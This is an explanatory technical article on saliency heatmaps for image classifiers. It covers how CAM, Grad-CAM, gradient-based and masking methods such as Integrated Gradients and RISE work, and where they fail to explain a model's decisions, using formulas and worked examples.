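# Saliency heatmaps for image classifiers: how Grad-CAM and Score-CAM work and what they leave unexplained

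## What a saliency heatmap is and which parts of a classifier it uses

A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay on an input image that shows a score for each region's influence on an image classifier's output. Red usually marks the highest scores. People make these maps because a modern classifier uses millions of learned weights to turn pixels into a label, and they can learn almost nothing about any single decision by reading those weights.

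In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) ran a photograph of a dog and a cat through VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It gave a score of 0.4 for "boxer" (the dog's breed) and 0.2 for "tiger cat". They then made a heatmap for each of these two classes. The one for "boxer" covers the dog and leaves out the cat, and the one for "tiger cat" does the reverse. Whoever makes a heatmap picks the target class, which is the class whose score the map should explain. It need not be the class with the highest score.

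### From pixels to class scores

Both maps are computed from numbers inside the network, a few steps before the final scores. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, which means that most of its layers slide small filters over a grid. The photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. A filter is a block of learned weights, three cells wide and three high in VGG-16. At every position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero (a step called ReLU). The result is high where the image matches the filter's pattern and low or zero elsewhere.

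Applying one filter at every position produces a grid of numbers, called activations, and the grid is called a feature map. A layer has many filters, called channels, and each has its own feature map. A channel uses the same weights at every position, so it responds to its pattern wherever the pattern occurs.

The patterns come from training rather than design. Training adjusts the weights until the class scores fit the labels of the training images. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives as typical examples edges and blotches of colour in the first layer and whole honeycomb or wheel-like patterns in higher layers. Later filters can respond to more complicated patterns because they take all the feature maps of the previous layer as input. A single filter in VGG-16's last convolutional layer takes in 512 feature maps and has 3 × 3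 × 512 = 4,608 weights.

Between blocks of convolutional layers sits a pooling step, which keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two square and so halves the width and height of every map. Simonyan and Zisserman, in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, who designed VGG-16, doubled the number of channels after each pooling step until it reached 512. The maps therefore shrink as they multiply:

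| Stage of VGG-16 | Grid | Number of maps |
|---|---|---|
| Input photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 (colours) |
| Block 1, two convolutional layers | 224 × 224 | 64 |
| Block 2, two layers | 112 × 112 | 128 |
| Block 3, three layers | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| Block 4, three layers | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| Block 5, three layers | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| After the final pooling step | 7 × 7 | 512 |

The last convolutional layer, at the end of block 5, matters most for heatmaps. For the dog-and-cat photograph it holds 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, or 100,352 activations. Each cell sits over a square of 16 by 16 pixels but draws on a much larger window. Simonyan and Zisserman note that two stacked three-by-three layers cover five by five pixels, and three cover seven by seven. Continuing that calculation through all the layers and pooling steps gives a window of 196 by 196 pixels, which is most of the photograph.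 A high activation in one cell therefore gives only the approximate location of the channel's pattern.

After the final pooling step, VGG-16 puts the remaining 25,088 numbers into one list and passes it through three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The first two layers produce 4,096 numbers each and the third produces 1,000. These numbers no longer correspond to positions in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it is the latest point at which the activations still have positions, and because they expected its channels to respond to fairly class-specific features, such as parts of objects.

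The 1,000 numbers at the end are the logits, one raw score per class. They can take any value, positive or negative. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that for class $c$ with logit $y^c$

$$p^c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

The 0.4 and 0.2 in the example are probabilities of this kind. Since the first is twice the second, the boxer logit must exceed the tiger-cat logit by ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the other 998 logits are. Heatmap methods often start from the logit instead of the probability, as Grad-CAM does. One good reason is that the probability of "boxer" can rise because the tiger-cat logit fell, even if nothing about the dog has changed.

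### Gradients, and explanation after training

Many heatmap methods rely on gradients. A gradient measures how fast an output changes when each input changes slightly. For example, a toy network with two inputs might compute the score $s = a^2 - 3b$, which is 1 at $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. Raising $a$ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.04, while raising $b$ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.03. The gradient at this point is therefore 4 for $a$ and −3 for $b$.

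In the toy example, taking $a$ from 2 to 0 would lower the score by 8 points if the gradient stayed at 4, but it actually lowers the score by 4, because the gradient shrinks as $a$ falls. So a gradient is reliable for small changes around the current input but may mislead about the effect of removing something altogether. The same principle applies to a real network, which has more inputs. The path from pixels to logits is one differentiable function, and a single backward pass gives the gradient of one class's logit with respect to every pixel, or every activation in a chosen layer.

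Nearly all saliency heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, meaning they are computed after a model is trained and without changing it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with intrinsic explanations, which are part of the model's own computation, as when a network first predicts a list of named features and then derives the label from that list. Post-hoc methods have the advantage of working on a network that someone else has already trained. Their drawback is that the explanation comes from a second calculation, which may match the model's own calculation well or badly.

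### Three routes to a map

The most direct way to make a heatmap is to compute the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to each pixel and colour each pixel by the size of its gradient. These maps show fine detail, but when Selvaraju and colleagues tried two popular refinements of this method on their photograph, the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" were nearly identical.

Masking methods don't use gradients. An experimenter covers one patch of the photograph, reruns the network, records how far the score falls, and repeats this for other patches. This only requires submitting images and reading the scores, so it also works on a vendor's model whose weights are secret. It is slow because each patch position needs its own run, and the covered image may be unlike anything in the training data. Innani and colleagues warn that blacking out part of a tissue slide produces something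 that is not tissue, which distorts the map.

The class activation map, or CAM, uses the feature maps instead. It multiplies each of the 512 maps by a channel weight for the target class and adds the results. Suppose one channel is active over the cat's flank and another over the dog's muzzle. For "tiger cat", the first channel gets a large weight and the second a near-zero or negative one, so the sum is high over the cat. For "boxer", the second channel gets the large weight, so the sum is high over the dog. Both heatmaps use the same feature maps with different weights.

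Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods and found that most of the methods differ in how they compute the weights, which layer they take the maps from, and how they evaluate the result. Grad-CAM derives the weights from gradients. Score-CAM masks the photograph with each feature map and takes that map's weight from the resulting score, so it combines masking with the weighted sum.

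A CAM from VGG-16's last convolutional layer is a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 numbers. Software enlarges it to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which creates the smooth contours in the finished picture but adds no information.

### Where the evidence lies and what the reason was

A heatmap for "tiger cat" shows only which regions of this photograph raised the tiger-cat score in this network, but many readers take it to show the model's reason for its answer. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their own example. Grad-CAM finds the cat easily, but the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. The stripes, ears and eyes all lie within the same highlighted region.

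*xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) summarizes the purpose of saliency maps with the question "Where does the model look?" The phrase is convenient but slightly inaccurate, because VGG-16 processes every pixel of every image and has nothing that corresponds to a gaze.

The choice of target class can mislead too. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the dog-and-cat photograph imperceptibly until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability of 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, which is reasonable if the aim is to locate the dog. But someone who saw only that map would think it looked sensible and wouldn't know that the network had classified the image as an airliner.

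Faithfulness and localisation are separate standards for judging a saliency map. Faithfulness is how far the map reflects what the model used, and localisation is how well it matches the object or finding that people have marked in the image. The two can give different results when a model relies on the wrong feature. Durak, Aktas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, describe classifiers for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map of such a classifier would highlight the drain and match a radiologist's outline of the pneumothorax poorly. An unfaithful map might highlight the right part of the chest, match the outline well, and hide the classifier's fault. Durak and colleagues consider the unfaithful map more worrying, because nobody can tell it from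 a faithful one by looking at it.

### What people use heatmaps for

One use of heatmaps is locating objects without training a model to locate them. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest area in which a Grad-CAM map exceeded 15 percent of its maximum, then compared it with boxes that people had drawn. The network, VGG-16, had been trained with class labels but no boxes. The top class and its box were both right for about 43 percent of the test images. The network got the class wrong for 30 percent, so the box was right in roughly 62 percent of the cases where the class was right. Only the location matters for this use, so a map that finds the object for odd reasons is still useful.

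A heatmap must be faithful to a model to help find its faults. Selvaraju and colleagues adapted VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using images from a search engine, and it reached 82 percent accuracy on a separate test set. Heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested a gender stereotype. The training images supported this: 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, while keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90 percent. The count and the retraining are stronger evidence of the bias than the heatmaps alone.

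The third use is justifying a decision to a user, such as a radiologist who opens a chest scan and sees a warm-coloured patch over a suspected nodule. This is arguably the most demanding use, because the radiologist usually cannot see the training images or retrain the model, and so can judge the decision by little more than whether the patch seems to be in the right place.

The use of these maps is best documented in medicine. Durak and colleagues call the saliency map the most widely used explanation method in radiology, and Innani and colleagues, after surveying more than 100 studies, report that visualisation is also the main use of explanation methods in pathology research. Fotopoulos (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, counted 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024, of which 305 relied on post-hoc methods, most often visualisation (163 studies). The search looked for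 papers about explainability, so these figures show how researchers explain their models when they do, but give little indication of how often they do so. Durak and colleagues cite a broader review of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning, published from 2016 to early 2021. Of these, 179 (37 percent) included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured the quality of its explanations.

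Many current vision models are transformers, though convolutional networks were still the largest group in the cancer-imaging studies, with 149 of the 260 that used deep learning. Fotopoulos notes a marked rise in transformers from 2023. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. It has no convolutional feature maps to add up, but Eshghi and colleagues list a family of CAM-style methods that use patch tokens instead, so Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that CAM techniques no longer suit vision transformers seems too strong. A token's position is weaker evidence of where its content came from, however, because attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, whereas convolution ties an activation to its surroundings.

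## Measuring the influence of single pixels

Pixel-level methods give every pixel its own score, while a CAM from VGG-16 scores only the cells of a 14 by 14 grid. Some pixel-level methods use gradients, and others use masking.

### The gradient of the class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. There, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

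$$y^c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Here $y^c$ is the logit of the target class, $x$ lists all the pixel values, and $w$ holds a gradient for each of them. A colour pixel has three gradients (red, green and blue), and the map keeps the largest in absolute size:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

A pixel is bright if a small change to it would raise or lower the class score a lot. Computing the whole map takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

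Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give a possible reason for ignoring the sign of the gradient. A ball is evidence for "ball" whether it is dark on a bright background, which gives negative gradients, or white on a dark one, which gives positive gradients. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, but that the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which were always white in their data. They also advise capping the values at the 99th percentile before colouring the map, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest almost black.

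Gradient maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with a network trained only on class labels. With five guesses allowed per image, their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which had used location labels in training. Their result depended partly on a colour-based segmentation step, which they added because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

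### Noise

Most gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over places that seem irrelevant. These pixels may really matter to the network, or the gradient may fluctuate so much between nearly identical images that its value for any one image means little. Smilkov and colleagues favoured the second explanation. To look for evidence, they changed a photograph in small steps into a copy that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel changed considerably.

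Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph:

$$\hat{M}^c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M^c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies and got the best results from noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

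The maps look cleaner but are not clearly more faithful. Smilkov and colleagues judged them by eye, on 200 images, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also points out that added noise can push a white pixel's value above the maximum, so some of the averaged gradients come from inputs that could not be real photographs. It estimates the resulting extra noise at up to 12.62 percent.

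Some of the speckle depends on how the network was trained. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares ordinary networks with networks that had adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training concentrated the maps in fewer pixels, raising a measure of this concentration from 0.49 to 0.68. It also cut accuracy from 90.9 to 80.5 percent and made the maps slightly less stable between images with similar logits. The cleaner map comes from a different and less accurate network, so it is little help in explaining a model already in use.

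### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation produces much sharper pictures by changing the backward pass. Recall that a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that arrives at it on the way back. The ordinary gradient passes $R$ on if $z$ was positive and otherwise passes on zero. Guided Backpropagation adds a second condition:

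$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R$$

Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose $z$ was positive and $R = -2$, which means that raising this ReLU's output would lower the class score. The ordinary gradient passes on −2, while Guided Backpropagation passes on 0. Guided Backpropagation still takes one forward and one backward pass.

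*Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced Guided Backpropagation, acknowledges that the result is not a true gradient. The change also prevents the method from identifying anything that counts against the class, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. In the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps for some photographs but often failed on those with uniform backgrounds. It also fails randomisation tests, which check whether a map changes when someone scrambles the network's weights. I expect many readers would prefer its maps on looks alone, which is a reason to be careful with them.

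### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes small changes, but people usually want to know how much a pixel contributed to the score. A common attempt at this multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how much the score changes when the input goes from zero to its actual value. The estimate is exact for a linear model. For the nonlinear toy network $s = a^2 - 3b$ at $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the products are 8 and −3, which add up to 5, although the score is 1.

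Multiplying by the input also gives any pixel with the value 0 a score of 0. If black has the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Many networks subtract the average colour first, so pixels of that colour get a score of 0 instead. The maps look crisper than plain gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues note that some of the crispness may come from the photograph itself.

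A more serious error occurs when the score has stopped rising. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output is 0 at $x = 0$, rises in step with $x$ until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Both methods therefore assign $x$ an importance of 0, although $x$ is the only input and raised the output from 0 to 1. This is the saturation problem, which could occur in an image classifier when an object is so obvious that small changes to its pixels no longer alter the score.

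Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by adding up gradients along the way from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y^c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, the method starts from a black image, gradually brightens it into the photograph, and records each pixel's gradient at every stage. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by that pixel's total change. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the total change of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the output rose.

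The scores from Integrated Gradients always add up to the difference between the image's class score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. For the toy network $s = a^2 - 3b$ with a baseline of zero, the method gives 4 to $a$ and −3 to $b$, which sum to the difference of 1.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 percent of the integral. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the right total and using more steps if they don't. For $f$ at $x = 2$, 20 evenly spaced steps give 0.9 and 300 give 0.993, if one counts the gradient at the corner as 0.

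The result also depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues want an image that contains no evidence and has a class score near zero, and they suggest black for photographs. An image of random noise would also qualify but would give a different map. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives any pixel identical to the baseline a score of zero, so a black baseline hides the black ball again. Integrated Gradients doesn't remove the speckle either, and Bhusal and colleagues describe its maps as often noisy and unstable.

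Shrikumar and colleagues proposed another solution, DeepLIFT, which also uses a baseline but passes differences in activation, rather than gradients, back through the network. Its scores are also complete. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the credit between pixels differently. SHAP, a popular family of methods, uses Shapley values from game theory. It switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because raising $x_2$ alone never increases the output along the path. Shapley values give each input half. Both answers add up to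 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion measures the effect of removing something by removing it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If $x^{(q)}$ is the photograph with the square at position $q$, the influence of that position is the drop in probability:

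$$D(q) = p^c(x) - p^c(x^{(q)})$$

In one test, the photograph showed a Pomeranian (a small dog) and a ball. For most positions of the square, the top label stayed "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the top label changed to "tennis ball".

The cost depends on how finely the square moves. A square of 64 by 64 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 × 21 = 441 positions on a 224 by 224 image, and each needs a forward pass. The size of the square matters too, because covering one piece of evidence may have no effect if another piece is sufficient. Suppose the score is

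$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for a cat's two ears and both equal 1. The score is 1 if at least one ear is visible and 0 if neither is. A square that covers one ear at a time never changes the score, so occlusion gives both ears zero. The plain gradient is zero as well. Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 to each.

Random masks can deal with this case because they sometimes hide both ears. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's importance as the average class score over all the masks that leave that pixel visible. They estimate it from $N$ random masks $M_i$:

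$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a pixel, $x \odot M_i$ is the photograph with mask $i$ applied, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average share of the image that stays visible. If each mask keeps each ear with probability one half, an ear scores 1, because the output is 1 whenever that ear is visible. An irrelevant background pixel scores 0.75, the chance that at least one ear is visible. So RISE ranks the ears above the background, but only the differences within a map are meaningful, because even an irrelevant pixel scores above zero.

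Hiding each pixel independently would create strange high-contrast patterns and require a huge number of samples. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw each mask on a 7 by 7 grid, enlarge it smoothly and shift it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper network. In one photograph of several sheep, which ResNet-50 also labelled "cow", the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Other maps were noisy, especially where objects differed in size. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports a later masking method that halves the computing time by choosing its samples more systematically.

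Every masking method risks measuring the effect of the mask itself. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an oval patch of a photograph appears on a plain background, a classifier may label it "balloon". Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about altered pixels in general. A blurred mask avoids sharp edges but may leave enough information for the network to recognise what is underneath.

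| Method | Passes for one map | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Noise, saturation |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Saturation, ignores zero-valued pixels |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | Drops evidence against the class |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 of each | Some samples outside the valid range |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 of each | Depends on the baseline |
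| Occlusion | 441 forward, with the settings above | Unnatural images, misses redundant evidence |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 forward | Unnatural images, sampling noise |

The masking methods need less computation than the table suggests when producing maps for many classes. Each forward pass returns scores for all 1,000 classes, so the same passes can supply every map, whereas gradient methods need new backward passes for each class.

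### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that inferring a model's behavior from the scores of a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing. A method is linear if the scores it gives a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The result holds for any moderately rich class of models, which includes neural networks.

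A small example conveys the idea. Compare three functions of one input, all at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0:

- $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is flat at $x = 2$
- $g(x) = x/2$, which is rising
- $h(x) = 2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which climbs to 2 at $x = 1$ and is falling at $x = 2$

All three equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal the total change in output, so every complete method gives a score of 1 in all three cases. Someone who sees only that score cannot tell whether raising $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity helps extend the problem to models with many inputs.

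The plain gradient does distinguish the three functions, with values of 0, 0.5 and −1. The theorem does not apply to the gradient because it is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues confirm that it works for very small changes. In the saturation example, by contrast, the gradient was the method that failed. The two examples concern different questions, since Integrated Gradients divides up the difference from a baseline, while the gradient describes what happens close to the actual image. Many readers of a heatmap probably don't know which of the two it shows.

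The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but it doesn't show that they do fail on a typical trained network. Real classifiers may behave better than $h$, though all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested on image models performed close to chance, which is some evidence against this. They instead propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model repeatedly. For example, to learn whether a cat's stripes matter, one can edit out the stripes in many photographs and see whether the label changes.

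Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss CAM methods, and their proof does not automatically apply to them. Grad-CAM isn't complete, because it sets negative values to zero and its map generally doesn't add up to a change in the class score. But CAM methods aren't incomplete by definition, since *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) brings DeepLIFT's complete scores to CAM. Falling outside the theorem is no evidence that a method is reliable.

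### Why practitioners moved to feature maps

Pixel-gradient maps for different classes often look nearly the same, as they did for the dog-and-cat photograph. This more practical problem led people away from pixel gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues measured it by showing people a map and asking which class it was for. People were right 44 percent of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53 percent with Deconvolution, a related method whose maps are less attractive. Multiplying either kind of map by a Grad-CAM map raised the figure to 61 percent.

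Smilkov and colleagues also found that, of the methods they compared, Guided Backpropagation was the weakest at separating classes, but they did not determine why. One plausible reason is that the backward signals for "boxer" and "tiger cat" pass through the same early layers, which respond to the edges and textures of both animals. Guided Backpropagation also discards negative signals, including any that mark the cat as evidence against "boxer".

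A CAM method avoids the early layers by using the last convolutional layer's feature maps, but the resulting heatmap is much coarser. The method also has to weight each map, because a map can be very active and still matter little for the target class. In another of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, which showed a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

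## Computing a Grad-CAM heatmap

A CAM method needs a weight for every feature map. The original CAM takes these weights from the classifier's last layer, which limits it to networks whose final layers have a particular structure. Grad-CAM computes them from gradients, so it works with nearly any convolutional network.

### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with the average of its cells. A single linear layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells in a map, and $w^c_k$ the learned weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Then

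$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The second form only changes the order of addition. The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map, and the logit is exactly the average of its cells. Zhou and colleagues left out the constant that a linear layer usually adds because it hardly affected the results. Computing the map requires no gradients or extra passes. In one of their examples, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

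Average pooling also affects what the network learns. Inactive cells lower the average, so a channel gets a higher average if it responds to every distinctive part of an object. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation, so a channel can get a high value by responding to a single part. Zhou and colleagues found that networks with the two kinds of pooling classified photographs about equally well, but those with average pooling located objects better.

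VGG-16 lacks the required final layers because three fully connected layers follow its convolutional layers. Zhou and colleagues removed them, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, average pooling and a linear layer, and trained the modified network further on 1.3 million images. Its error rate rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent. The error rate of AlexNet, an older network, rose more, from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, and adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9 percent. A more basic problem is that the map explains the rebuilt network rather than the original one.

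### The steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues kept the weighted sum and replaced the learned weight with an average gradient, which exists whatever layers come next, as long as they are differentiable. The full procedure is:

1. Choose a target class $c$ and a convolutional layer, usually the last one.
2. Run the image through the network. Keep the layer's feature maps $A^k$ (after their ReLU) and the logit $y^c$.
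3. Run a backward pass from $y^c$ to the chosen layer, which gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map.
4. Average each map's gradients over its cells to get the channel weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

5. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight, add the results, and replace negative values with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

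6. Enlarge $L^c$ to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation.
7. Normalise the map by dividing it by its largest value, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Then colour it and lay it over the image.

For VGG-16's last convolutional layer, step 4 reduces 100,352 gradients to 512 weights. If every cell of map $k$ rose by a small amount $\delta$, the logit would rise by about $Z\alpha^c_k\delta$, where $\alpha^c_k$ is the map's weight. The method also takes little compute, because the backward pass stops at the chosen layer instead of continuing to the pixels. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches it in essentially this form.

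The target can be any differentiable output, not only a class. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a model that answers questions about photographs, and asked it what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

### A network small enough to calculate by hand

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels, each with a 2 by 2 feature map, and a linear layer (the "head") computes the logit directly from all eight activations. The activations and the head's weights are

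$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first channel is active on the left of the image and the second on the right. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives a logit of $4 \times 1 + 2 \times (-1) = 2$, since the other six products are zero.

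The head is linear, so each activation's gradient is simply its weight. The average of $W^1$ is $2/4 = 0.5$ and the average of $W^2$ is $-1/4 = -0.25$. These are the channel weights. The weighted sum and the final map are

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2&-0.5\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by 2 makes the top-left cell 1 and the bottom-left cell 0.5. The finished picture would show a red patch at the top left and a weaker patch below it, even though the head doesn't use the bottom row.

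### When Grad-CAM and CAM agree

If a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM up to a constant, apart from the ReLU. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, give a short derivation. In such a network, each activation $A^k_{ij}$ enters the logit exactly once, multiplied by $w^c_k/Z$. That is its gradient:

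$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

The gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so averaging changes nothing and $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k/Z$. Substituting this into step 5 gives

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M^c)$$

On a 14 by 14 grid, every Grad-CAM value is 196 times smaller than in the original CAM, and normalising removes this factor. In line with the derivation, Selvaraju and colleagues measured identical localisation errors for Grad-CAM and CAM on GoogLeNet, which already has the final layers that CAM requires.

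The 2 by 2 network has a different kind of head, which gives each position its own weight. If we replaced it with average pooling followed by weights of 2 and −1, every gradient would be 0.5 in the first map and −0.25 in the second. The channel weights and the heatmap would stay the same, but the logit would be $2 \times 1.5 - 1 \times 1.5 = 1.5$ instead of 2. Two heads that compute different functions can therefore have the same Grad-CAM map, and the equivalence with CAM is no guarantee for VGG-16, whose fully connected layers also use positions.

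### Why average the gradients?

Averaging the gradients gives each feature map a single weight, which limits what the heatmap can show. Draelos and Carin point out that each weighted feature map must keep the original map's pattern if its weight is positive, or exactly invert it if the weight is negative. The gradients may indicate that a channel counts for the class in one place and against it in another, but a single weight cannot represent both.

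Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) argue in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* that the restriction is also mathematically unnecessary. A linear approximation of the logit multiplies each activation by its own gradient, and the gradient can differ between positions. In their view, averaging the gradients mainly smooths the map, and the amount of smoothing isn't deliberately chosen.

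*CAMERAS* (2021) criticises the single weight for discarding information, but notes that averaging dampens the sharp changes in gradient that can follow a small change in activation. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the average gradient with the largest gradient in each map and got nearly equal localisation errors, 59.65 and 59.96 percent. Both options reduce the map to one number, so the comparison is little help in judging whether reducing it was a good idea.

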